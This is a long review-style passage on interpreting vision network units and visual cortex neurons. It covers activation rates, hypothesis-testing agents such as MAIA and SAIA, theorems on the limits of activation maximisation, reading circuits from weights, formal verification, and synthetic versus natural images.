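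On ResNet-50, the labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But the method drops every label that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average. For example, four labels with rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% average 55%, and dropping the last two raises the average to 85% without improving any label. When Ji and colleagues left out this step, their average was 73%. That is a fairer comparison with 58%, though it still excludes the units without a clear preference.

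A high activation rate is good evidence that a label's images activate the unit, since a random photograph would pass only 1% of the time. But the test includes no images that the unit should not respond to if the label is correct. If a unit responds to all pets, "dog" could score 100%, and the test would not show that the unit also responds to cats.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

*Letting the neural code speak* applies a similar procedure to 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. The tests use a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on recordings to predict the neuron's responses. The twin ranks 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. A language model reads captions of the top 15 and describes what excites the neuron. For neurons that fire steadily enough for a drop to be visible, it also reads captions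 of the bottom 15 and describes what suppresses them. An image generator draws new pictures from each description, and a computer rotates, shifts and rescales them to get the most extreme predicted response.

For 96% of V4 neurons, the best picture produced a higher predicted response than 95% of photographs did. Random photographs that went through the same adjustments did this for only 9% of neurons. Pictures meant to suppress the neurons brought 98% of them below the lowest 5% of responses, compared with 13% for random photographs. In V1, descriptions of what excites a neuron worked equally well, but descriptions of what suppresses it worked for only 57% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

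If a hypothesis also describes what silences a neuron, it can fail in a way that the activation rate does not measure. Even so, the test is lenient. It counts only the best picture for each neuron, and the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, so a picture can pass with a response far below those to the top 15. The pictures are also made from the descriptions being tested, so none shows what a rival description would predict. One neuron's description correctly mentioned an eye-like shape, but the new pictures did not fully reflect that the neuron responds to the shape regardless of background colour.

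The researchers did not show the new pictures to the monkeys or revise a description when its pictures failed. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

### Agents that revise their hypotheses

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system designed to revise its hypotheses about a unit and built from a language model that can also interpret images. MAIA can look up the photographs that activate the unit most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the activations. It proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, and changes the hypothesis if the result doesn't fit. For the clock unit, it could generate a picture of a square clock or paint out the hands in an existing picture. The researchers tested MAIA on several trained networks and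 on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts.

MAIA can use these tools to look for counterexamples, but it decides whether to do so. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to name visual concepts. The paper's instructions suggest one to three pictures or edits per experiment and let the agent stop once it is confident, with a limit of 25 rounds. An agent that has tried only pictures that fit its guess may become confident too early. MAIA also sometimes fails to produce an answer. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with a newer language model, it gave no description on the first attempt for about 10 units in one network and 20 in another.

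*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent, SAIA, that must search for counterexamples to its own conclusions. SAIA studies a network's score for a whole category, such as "teddy bear", and looks for what else the score depends on. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of two sets of pictures. Both sets show teddy bears, but only one has the proposed feature. If the scores for the two sets do not differ enough, SAIA has to reconsider. In one case, it had concluded that the network gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The test showed that bears a child was playing with scored highest, so SAIA refined its hypothesis.

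To check SAIA's answers, Li and colleagues built 130 recognition systems with known dependencies. For example, a system might give a bird its full score only when the bird is on a beach. SAIA's answers improved with repeated rounds of testing and were better than those of agents that did not test their conclusions. Among existing networks, SAIA found one that recognises teachers by the classroom behind them and another, designed for self-driving cars, that relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These results concern a network's final scores and don't show that SAIA would do as well on a hidden unit, where nobody knows in advance which category to put in the pictures.

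The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) comes closest to the ideal of testing rival hypotheses against each other. It keeps several hypotheses about a language model unit at once. For each, it writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 closely matched texts that should not, and it revises the hypotheses according to where they fail. However, even if none of the 12 matched texts activates the unit, as many as 22% of similar texts could still do so, by the same 95% limit that applies to random photographs.

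### Testing only what someone thought of

The main objection to targeted stimuli is that they test only the hypotheses that someone thought of. The curve researchers drew angles because the unit's response to straight edges had suggested a rival hypothesis, and without that clue they might not have tested it. A person who believed that unit 4e:55 detects cats would probably test it with dogs, foxes and fur coats. The results would all support that belief, and the person would find out that the unit also responds to cars only if somebody happened to show it one.

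Automation may not help much here. The same language model often generates both the hypothesis and the counterexamples, and an image generator can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to produce. *Letting the neural code speak* acknowledges that the training data of its caption writer, image generator and digital twins overlap heavily with the photograph collection it searches, so some of their agreement may come from this shared data.

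Supporters of targeted stimuli reply that hypotheses can come from anywhere, including the open-ended methods that they consider insufficient as tests. Images synthesised to excite the curve units most showed unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This led the researchers to hypothesise that the lines might come from the spokes of wheels or the marks on a clock's rim, might help the network detect fur, or might be a side effect of how the network builds its curve units. Drawings with and without each kind of line could help decide between these hypotheses. Similarly, photographs showing the tops of cups and pans suggested a hypothesis about unit 4a:406 that the drawn curves had not.

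This reply is convincing for any trigger that turns up even once in a photograph collection or a search, since a single photograph of a car among the cats is enough to suggest the right experiment. But it doesn't address triggers that every search misses. The curve researchers argue that they are unlikely to have missed anything big when photographs, synthesised images, drawings and the network's weights all lead to the same conclusion. They also claim that the curve units have no meaningful second function, although by their own account the experiments show only that any such function would have to be rare.

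## The view that stimulation must be joined to knowledge of the wiring

The curve researchers also had evidence from the network's weights. Some researchers think this kind of evidence is essential. Researchers can test only a finite number of photographs, synthesised images and drawings, so to rule out an untested trigger they have to know how the unit calculates its activation.

Suppose the clock unit receives signals from three units in the previous layer, which respond to round rims ($r$), clock hands ($h$) and spokes ($s$). Each signal lies between 0 and 1, and the clock unit's activation is

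$$a = \max(0,\ 2r + h - 3s - 1.5)$$

A rim with hands gives 1.5, a bare rim gives 0.5, and a rim with spokes gives 0. If the rim unit is inactive, the sum is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. This holds for every possible picture, and no number of photographs could have established that.

### Predicting a unit from its two extreme images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much a researcher without knowledge of the wiring could learn from activation maximisation, even if the search worked perfectly. They imagined that the researcher has the picture that excites a unit most, $x_{\max}$, the picture that excites it least, $x_{\min}$, and the two activations, $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. The researcher may use any method to predict the unit's activation for any picture from these. The error is the largest difference, $|a(x) - \hat a(x)|$,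 between the actual activation $a(x)$ and the predicted activation $\hat a(x)$ over all possible pictures $x$.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a guess that needs no skill. The user predicts the halfway value, $(a_{\max} + a_{\min})/2$, for every picture. Since no activation lies outside the range,

$$\max_x |a(x) - \hat a(x)| \le \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{2}$$

If activations run from 0 to 1, someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. This guess ignores both pictures.

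By Theorem 1, for many kinds of unit no cleverer method can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever the method, and whatever the unit $a$, there is another unit $a'$ of the same kind with the same two extreme pictures and the same two activations, for which

$$\max_x |a'(x) - \hat a(x)| \ge \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof compares two units about which the user has the same information. The pictures vary in one property from 0 to 1, and both units have their lowest activation, 0, at 0.2 and their highest, 1, at 0.8. The first unit stays at 0 until the property reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1 at 0.8 and stays there. The second starts climbing at 0.2, reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5, their activations are therefore 0 and 1. The user must make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't even tell whether the activation at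 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is the subject of Theorem 2.

Neither unit's activation ever falls as the property increases, both graphs consist of straight pieces, and a neural network can compute either one exactly. Knowing these things about a unit therefore doesn't help. Other kinds of knowledge help a little, and a few help completely:

| What the user knows about the unit | Error that no method can be sure to avoid, as a share of the unit's range |
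|---|---|
| Nothing | At least half |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | At least half |
| Its graph consists of straight or flat pieces (piecewise affine) | At least half |
| It never falls, or never rises, as its inputs increase (monotonic) | At least half |
| It changes by at most a known $L$ per unit of distance | At least half, unless $L$ is small |
| Its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | At least a quarter |
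| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | At least half for some units |
| It is affine with a single input | None |
| It is constant | None |

The limit $L$ helps only if it is tight. In the example above, the two extremes are 0.6 apart, so the activation must climb at an average rate of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The lookalikes climb twice as fast, at about 3.3, so a limit of 3 would rule out both of them, but a limit of 4 would rule out neither.

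The result for affine units is the most surprising, because few rules are simpler than a weighted sum. Take two units with inputs from 0 to 1, where $x_1$ is the amount of rim in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of clock hands:

$$a_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad a_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both units have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), a complete clock, and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), a blank picture. At (1, 0), a rim without hands, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The user can't tell from the extremes which unit responds mainly to rims and which mainly to hands, and if they make the same prediction for both units' responses to the bare rim, it will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

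Geirhos and colleagues use a more extreme pair, equivalent to $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$. Both reach a maximum at (1, 0) and a minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. In their proof, they count every affine unit with its minimum at (0, 0) as one that the user can recover. The rims and hands show that this is wrong, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### How much this says about real units

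The theorems concern what a user can guarantee for a whole class of units. They show that every unit has a troublesome lookalike, but not how often training produces one. A user might still predict a particular trained unit's behaviour very well from its synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and leave the typical case as an open problem, though they argue that their lookalikes are simple enough for a network to learn.

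The result for trained networks is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof relies on training data invented for each lookalike. The inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, and the data are chosen so that the lookalike is the best possible fit. Nobody trains image networks on inputs like these. However, researchers have deliberately built networks whose synthesised or top-activating images mislead while their ordinary behaviour stays almost unchanged.

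The theorems also assume that the user sees only the two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the reasoning extends to the top five or ten images, and for a black box no finite number would be enough. But extra tests reveal much more once the user knows what kind of rule the unit follows. For the pair of weighted sums, a single picture of a bare rim shows which one the unit computes. Working out a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in a colour picture takes 150,529 tests, which a computer could run in a fraction of a second. A black picture gives the constant, and each picture with just one value raised to 1 then gives the weight for that value.

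A penalty on the search can help such a user too. If the search maximises $a(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, it ends at (0.9, 0.1) for the first unit and (0.1, 0.9) for the second, so the synthesised image shows the weights. Only someone who already knows that the unit is a weighted sum can read the image this way.

If simple rules are easier to recover, people should find nearly linear units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They used existing data on how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones with the help of synthesised images. For each unit, they started a search from photographs and measured how sharply it changed direction at each step. People tended to do better on units for which the search turned less in the first steps, with a correlation of −0.36. This is slight support at best, because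 the correlation was weaker over all 512 steps and a second measure of straightness showed no relation to people's performance.

### Rebuilding the curve units by hand

A unit deep in a network computes a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer, not of pixels, and sets negative totals to zero. Olah and colleagues therefore study circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them.

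The curve units of InceptionV1 get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one earlier unit to one curve unit form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each position. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid are arranged in a curve, so the curve unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier units that prefer the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern rotates from one curve unit to the next, in step with the orientation each prefers. This description is slightly approximate, because the network applies these weights in two stages and sets negative values to zero in between.

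In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of this algorithm by setting the weights of a new network by hand, using the main ideas they had found in InceptionV1's weights. They then ran both networks on drawn curves of various radii and orientations, and the handmade units responded approximately as the originals did.

This is a demanding test, because someone who had misread the weights would probably have built units that responded to the wrong curves. But the comparison used only drawn curves, so if the original units also responded to something other than curves, the handmade units could lack that response and still match them on every curve.

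Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Many small weights can together have a large effect. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with a weight of 1 and 6,000 with a weight of 0.01, and every input lies between 0 and 1. The strong inputs can contribute at most 20, while the weak ones can contribute up to 60 if some picture activates them all. Reading only the 20 largest weights would not rule this out.

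A unit's large weights can point to a second trigger that a tester would never think to try, so reading them is the best way so far to find triggers that every search misses. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who took one of these for a dog detector might never show it a car, but anyone who read its weights would see the connection to the car unit and know to test it with a picture of a car.

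Weights also connect a unit to the later units that use it. The curve units feed into detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which is what we would expect if they detect curves. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measure how much hidden units contribute to a network's output, and argue that activations alone cannot determine these causal effects. A unit could respond strongly to a pattern yet hardly affect the network's answer.

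### Proving that there are no exceptions

If a network's weights are known, a computer can calculate an upper limit on a unit's activation without running the network on any image. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so the computer finds the highest total a first-layer unit could reach by setting every input with a positive weight to 1 and every input with a negative weight to 0. It reverses these settings to find the lowest total, then uses the resulting ranges as the inputs to the next layer and repeats the process layer by layer.

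The resulting limit holds for every possible picture, but it is often far too high. Suppose one unit computes $x$, another computes $1 - x$, and a third adds them, so that the third unit's activation is always 1. A calculation that uses only the range of each input, 0 to 1, gives a range of 0 to 2 for the total. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the limit excludes almost nothing.

Exact answers are possible because each unit of this type is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But 64 units have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on-off patterns. Programs called verifiers use limits like the one above to rule out many patterns at once, though the work can still grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

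Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to check circuits in small image networks. They define a circuit as a part of the network that should give nearly the same outputs as the whole when the rest is switched off. Researchers usually check this on sample pictures. Hadad and colleagues instead used the verifier to search for any picture, within a small distance of the samples, on which the outputs of the circuit and the full network differed by more than a set tolerance. If the verifier proves that no such picture exists, the circuit matches the network within that tolerance on all of the infinitely many pictures within that distance.

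They compared circuits selected in this way with circuits selected by samples alone:

| Pictures | Sample-checked circuits that held throughout the region | Average time to find a sample-checked circuit | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
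| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits always held, as the method requires, and were only slightly larger. For the colour photographs, they averaged about 19 parts, compared with 16 for the sample-checked circuits. In every collection, more than half of the sample-checked circuits failed, even though the verifier checked only pictures very similar to the samples. Untested inputs are therefore a real danger in these networks, even without a contrived rule.

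The proofs cover only these small neighbourhoods, which do not include pictures of something entirely different. They also concern the network's outputs, not what any hidden unit detects. In principle, a verifier could compare a handmade curve unit with the original in the same way, searching for any picture on which the two disagree. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art networks.

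### Wiring that is hard to read

Even complete access to the weights doesn't make a large network easy to understand, particularly when its units are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can consider separately.

One response is to replace the original units with learned ones that are easier to interpret, then examine the connections between the learned units. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does this for vision transformers and recovers a graph of connected concepts from the weights, which are the same for every input.

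Such connections can still mislead a reader who looks at the wrong ones. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a learned unit in a language model whose strongest direct connections were to the word fragments "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were essentially random and had no bearing on when the unit was active. The unit became active when it received a strong signal from a particular earlier unit, to which it was connected by very large weights. Finding this in the wiring required tracing the connections through that earlier unit.

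Another response is to train networks so that their weights are readable from the start. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network trained in the ordinary way was right 92.50% of the time, and its weights formed no recognisable image. The network trained with a different measure of error was right 92.49% of the time, and its weights for each digit looked like that digit. Making the weights readable barely changed accuracy here, but these networks have only one layer, so the comparison doesn't address the main difficulty of reading weights across several layers.

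Two people can also read different algorithms from the same wiring. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with six parts and two on-off inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its output is on when an odd number of the parts are on, which happens exactly when $x_2$ is on. One part copies $x_2$ and reproduces the output by itself. Two other parts reproduce it together, one by copying $x_1$ and the other by being on when the inputs differ. Both explanations are right for every input, and neither contains a part that could be left out.

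The wiring of living neurons is mostly unavailable. Researchers can read the weights of a neuron's digital twin, but many different twins would fit the finite set of recordings it learned from equally well, so proving something about one twin does not prove it about the neuron.

The most basic objection is that researchers name the parts of a circuit by looking at stimuli. In the example at the start of this section, the weights prove that the clock unit is silent whenever the rim unit is silent, but not that the rim unit responds only to rims. If it also responds to oranges, a picture of an orange could excite the clock unit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the weights become meaningful only once we understand the units they connect. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), methods for analysing circuits generally need activations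 from running the network, access to its internal states, or both.

A defender can reply that the rim unit depends on edge units, which depend on pixels, and that the chain ends there because pixels need no interpretation. A perfect verifier could trace the weights back to the pixels and find every picture that excites the clock unit. However, to prove that all those pictures contain clocks, it would need a definition of a clock in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. A curve of a given radius and orientation is much easier to define, so curve units are among the few for which such a proof is imaginable.

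## Do synthetic images find triggers that natural images miss?

Suppose a researcher has described what excites a unit after showing it thousands of photographs. Supporters of natural images expect a search with synthetic images to add little, because it may exaggerate something the photographs already showed or find a pattern that never occurs in the world and so doesn't matter. Supporters of synthesis expect it to find strong triggers that no practical collection of photographs contains. Researchers who build stimuli to test hypotheses would treat anything it finds as a suggestion that still needs testing, and those who study the wiring would add that finding nothing new proves very little.

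A synthetic image can excite a unit more than any photograph without revealing a new trigger. Suppose the clock unit gives 10 for the best photograph of a clock and 12 for a synthetic clock with an unusually bold rim. The label "clock" still fits, because both images show clocks. If the unit also gives 10 for a pattern of concentric rings, the label is wrong, even though the response is no stronger than to the photograph.

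### Neurons that respond more to synthetic images

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran closed-loop experiments on the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. Each search began with 40 random grey textures and continued for up to 250 generations. In between, the monkeys saw photographs and simple drawings for comparison.

The synthetic images became more effective in almost all of the 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to synthetic and comparison images differed significantly, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The difference was not significant in the other 21 experiments.

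Chance probably inflated the strongest responses in a search through thousands of images. For a fairer comparison, the researchers retested one neuron, Ri-10, two days after a search. They used the best synthetic image from each generation and 2,550 natural images, and averaged the responses over 10 to 12 presentations of each image. The synthetic images from later generations excited the neuron more than most or all of the natural ones.

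But these images may not have revealed anything new about Ri-10. The natural images that drove it most strongly showed monkey faces and torsos. Searches on three different days all ended with a brown object topped by a smaller, round, pink or brown area with dark spots, which could pass for a crude monkey. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images may exaggerate the properties a neuron responds to beyond anything the animal would normally see. The researchers also ran six searches in V1, where they could measure each site's preferred orientation with striped patterns. The synthetic images mostly contained that orientation. This shows that the search works, but here too it found a trigger that other stimuli had already revealed.

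A set of 2,550 images is also small. Even if the images had been a random sample and none had beaten the synthetic image, the $3/n$ limit would still allow about one photograph in 850 to beat it. The result can also depend on which photographs are chosen. In one of the few experiments where natural images did better, the neurons at the recording site responded most to pictures of a staff member who visited the monkeys daily in a protective mask and gown. These pictures beat the synthetic ones by only four impulses per second, and few photograph collections would have included them.

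Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, used a similar search in 252 experiments with two monkeys. They recorded from sites on an array of electrodes, where the signal can come from one neuron or several, and chose comparison images that already excited the site strongly. The table gives the share of experiments in which the final synthetic images excited the site more than the comparison images did:

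| Area | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Border of V1 and V2 | 96.6% of 29 | 88.6% of 35 |
| V4 | 78.6% of 28 | 66.7% of 30 |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 61.4% of 70 | 55.0% of 60 |

In the inferotemporal cortex, synthetic images did not evoke stronger responses than natural images about four times in ten. Well-chosen photographs may come close to the strongest possible stimulus for this area, or the searches may have ended too early. The second explanation is plausible because responses took about 17 generations to reach half their maximum in the inferotemporal cortex, compared with 10 to 12 at the border of V1 and V2.

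Sites in every area, even V1, responded more strongly to photographs than to traditional artificial stimuli such as blurred stripes, curved outlines and spirals. But in InceptionV1, drawn curves excited the curve units far more than typical photographs did. A synthetic image therefore excites a unit strongly only if it contains what the unit responds to, and for most neurons nobody knows what that is.

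The synthetic images that Rose and colleagues obtained from the border of V1 and V2 were often colourless contours, those from V4 included stripes and comma shapes, and those from the inferotemporal cortex had features reminiscent of faces, bodies and fruit. The images from all three regions were moderately complex and resembled the parts of natural scenes that the monkeys tended to look at. This fits the view that neurons respond to features that matter in the animal's world. However, the generator had learned from photographs, so its images would probably resemble natural scenes to some extent whatever the neurons responded to.

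### Images for face neurons that do not look like faces

Since the early 1980s, neuroscientists have described neurons in the inferotemporal cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These "face neurons" also respond to clocks and round fruit, but less strongly, which seemed to justify the label. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested the label with synthetic images in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if, after subtracting its background activity, it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

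On average, the images that the search produced for these neurons excited them about as much as faces did. One neuron fired 26 impulses per second above its background rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its own synthetic images. Bardon and colleagues then showed people 39 images made for face neurons and 47 made for neurons that did not favour faces, along with photographs. Some people said whether an image contained a face, and others rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5:

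| Images | Answered that there was a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Photographs of faces, redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Synthetic images for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Synthetic images for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, but people usually recognised the faces in the photographs it redrew, so its style alone doesn't explain why they saw so few faces in the synthetic images.

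The synthetic images excited face neurons strongly even though people rated them as not very face-like, so they are counterexamples to the claim that only faces excite these neurons strongly. Natural images alone would have given a researcher good reason to keep the label "face neuron". Across 131 natural images, these neurons tended to respond more strongly to images that people found more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44.

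The new trigger is still related to faces. When people chose between five categories, they picked "face" for 44% of the images made for face neurons, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When asked for one word, they most often wrote "monkey". Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but can also occur elsewhere. This makes the old label too narrow, just as "clock" would be too narrow for a unit that detects circles. However, the neurons belonged to monkeys and the viewers were human, so a monkey might see a face where people do not.

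Well-chosen photographs can also cast doubt on the label. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examines responses to objects in which people see a face, such as a leather belt with holes for eyes. Local features, such as dark holes and round shapes, mainly explained these responses, and the features didn't have to be arranged like a face. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found that face neurons also respond to parts of an image where something else, such as a body, indicates a face should be. The synthetic images added stronger responses. According to Bardon and colleagues, there had previously been no convincing evidence that an image without a face could excite these neurons as much as a face does.

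### Two generators, two sets of images

Photographs can also reveal that a neuron responds to a variety of images, which a search for one best image would miss. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, give the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Such a neuron could be polysemantic, or it could respond to a small feature in all three pictures that people overlook because they see whole objects.

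Wang and Ponce looked for shared features by running two searches at once on the same neurons. One used the kind of generator from the earlier monkey experiments, which tends to produce textures and loose shapes, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. At one site, the search with the first generator ended with a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search ended with a bird-like creature on grass. Both images excited the neurons about equally, and the edge of the bird's neck resembled the edge of the curved surface.

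Over all 154 pairs of searches, the evidence for shared features was statistically clear but weak. On one measure, two final images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for images from different sites. Wang and Ponce think shared local features explain their results better than unrelated triggers do, but a difference this small could still occur if many neurons were polysemantic.

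The two generators also differed in how often a search succeeded, meaning that it raised the response significantly above its starting level:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1, the texture generator every time produced images that excited the neurons much more than the starting images did. Someone who had used only the object generator might have concluded that no such images existed. The object generator's first images evoked stronger responses than the texture generator's, which left less room for improvement, but in V1 and V4 the texture generator's final images excited the neurons more than the object generator's did.

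When a search fails, researchers can check whether it stopped too early. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats a neuron's response as height in a landscape with many dimensions, and an ordinary tuning curve as a slice through that landscape. Around the images that the study's searches found, the response fell smoothly in a bell shape, as it would around a peak.

In 2026, they changed BigGAN's final images step by step in different directions. After searches that had raised the response strongly, 52% of the directions that significantly affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After less successful searches, 25% gave a bell shape and 36% gave a steady rise or fall. A steady rise means that an image further in that direction produces a stronger response, so the search had not reached a peak. A bell shape suggests that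 it had, but there could be a higher peak elsewhere, or an equally high one for a completely different trigger.

### Varied images for mouse neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for the many ways an image can change and still strongly excite a neuron. They recorded from thousands of V1 neurons while mice saw 5,100 natural images, and trained a digital twin on the responses overnight. They used the twin to synthesise the image with the highest predicted response for a neuron, then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of that maximum. The next day, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

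The varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image on average, somewhat less than predicted. The researchers also made control images by changing the best image in random directions, keeping them closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. The controls produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural images chosen to be equally close produced 63%. A neuron can therefore respond more strongly to an image that looks quite different from the best image than to one that looks more similar.

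For many neurons, the varied images showed that part of the area the neuron responds to needed a fixed pattern, while the rest could contain any piece of a particular texture. A single best image could not have revealed which part could vary. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. These produced 86% of the response to the varied images, whereas images that filled the whole area with texture produced only 31%.

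To test whether natural images could have revealed the same thing, the researchers ran more than 41 million pieces of photographs through the digital twins. On average, only 0.006% excited a given neuron as strongly as the varied images were designed to. At that rate, the 5,100 images in the original recording would be expected to include about 0.3 of these. For 63% of neurons, the search found at most 20. With 20 in 41 million, a random sample would need about 6 million pieces to have a 95% chance of including one, and showing them to a mouse at one a second would take about ten weeks.

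The pieces that strongly excited a neuron resembled its varied images but were less diverse. The synthetic images thus revealed triggers that occur in nature but that an ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss. The rarity figures come from the twins, so they depend on how well the twins predict responses to unusual images. The mouse recordings directly support only the claim that the varied images work better than the controls.

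### Regions of the human brain

The results are more mixed for whole regions of the human brain. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) started with models trained on brain scans of eight people to predict a region's response to an image. For each of three regions, they used the models to pick the best 40 of 72,000 photographs and to make 40 synthetic images. They then showed both sets to six other people in a scanner.

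Synthetic images and photographs did not produce significantly different responses in the regions that respond most to faces and bodies. Photographs produced stronger responses in the region that responds most to written words. The researchers also looked at neighbouring regions for which they had not designed the images. Synthetic images produced stronger responses in one face region and one body region, and the result in that face region appeared again in a second session with images tailored to each person. Photographs produced stronger responses in another face region and another word region.

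The choice of generator may explain part of this. Gu and colleagues used a version of BigGAN, which was trained to generate objects and may be poor at generating legible words. They also used the same models to search for photographs in a much larger collection than a monkey can see in a session. When models helped select the photographs as well, synthetic images had no consistent advantage. But a brain scan averages over many neurons, so a trigger that excites only a few of them could easily go unnoticed.

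### Artificial units

Artificial units allow a much larger comparison. Ponce and colleagues ran their search on 100 random units in each of four layers of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and compared the results with more than 1.4 million photographs. In every layer, the synthetic images usually excited a unit more than any photograph did. For those units, if the photographs were a random sample, at most about two in a million photographs could be expected to excite the unit more than the synthetic image.

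A higher activation doesn't show that a synthetic image contains a new trigger. The best synthetic image for the output unit "honeycomb" produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best of 1.4 million photographs. Suppose the unit's activation is proportional to the area that honeycomb covers. If the best photograph is 70% honeycomb, an image filled with honeycomb would produce 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as much activation without any new trigger.

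Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, found clearer cases of unrelated triggers. They made 500,000 adversarial images by altering each of 50,000 photographs in ten slightly different ways, each meant to make a group of networks assign the photograph to a different wrong category. For each unit, they compared the 1% of ordinary photographs that excited it most with the top 1% of adversarial images.

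In ordinary photographs, unit 147 of the network VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads. The adversarial images that activated it most showed various other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. The unit did not respond to altered photographs of real birds. A bird's head was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong response.

More generally, the more a unit's top photographs came from a few related categories, the less its top adversarial images tended to show those categories, and the more often the network had misclassified those images into them. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units respond to patches that help the network choose a category, and do not truly detect objects.

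Their method makes this result less surprising. They changed each image until the network gave a chosen wrong answer, and a network can't switch its answer to "bird" unless some of the units that lead to that answer become more active. Adversarial images are therefore likely to excite bird units. The counterexamples are real, but they are altered photographs, and "bird head" may still be an accurate label for unit 147 on ordinary ones.

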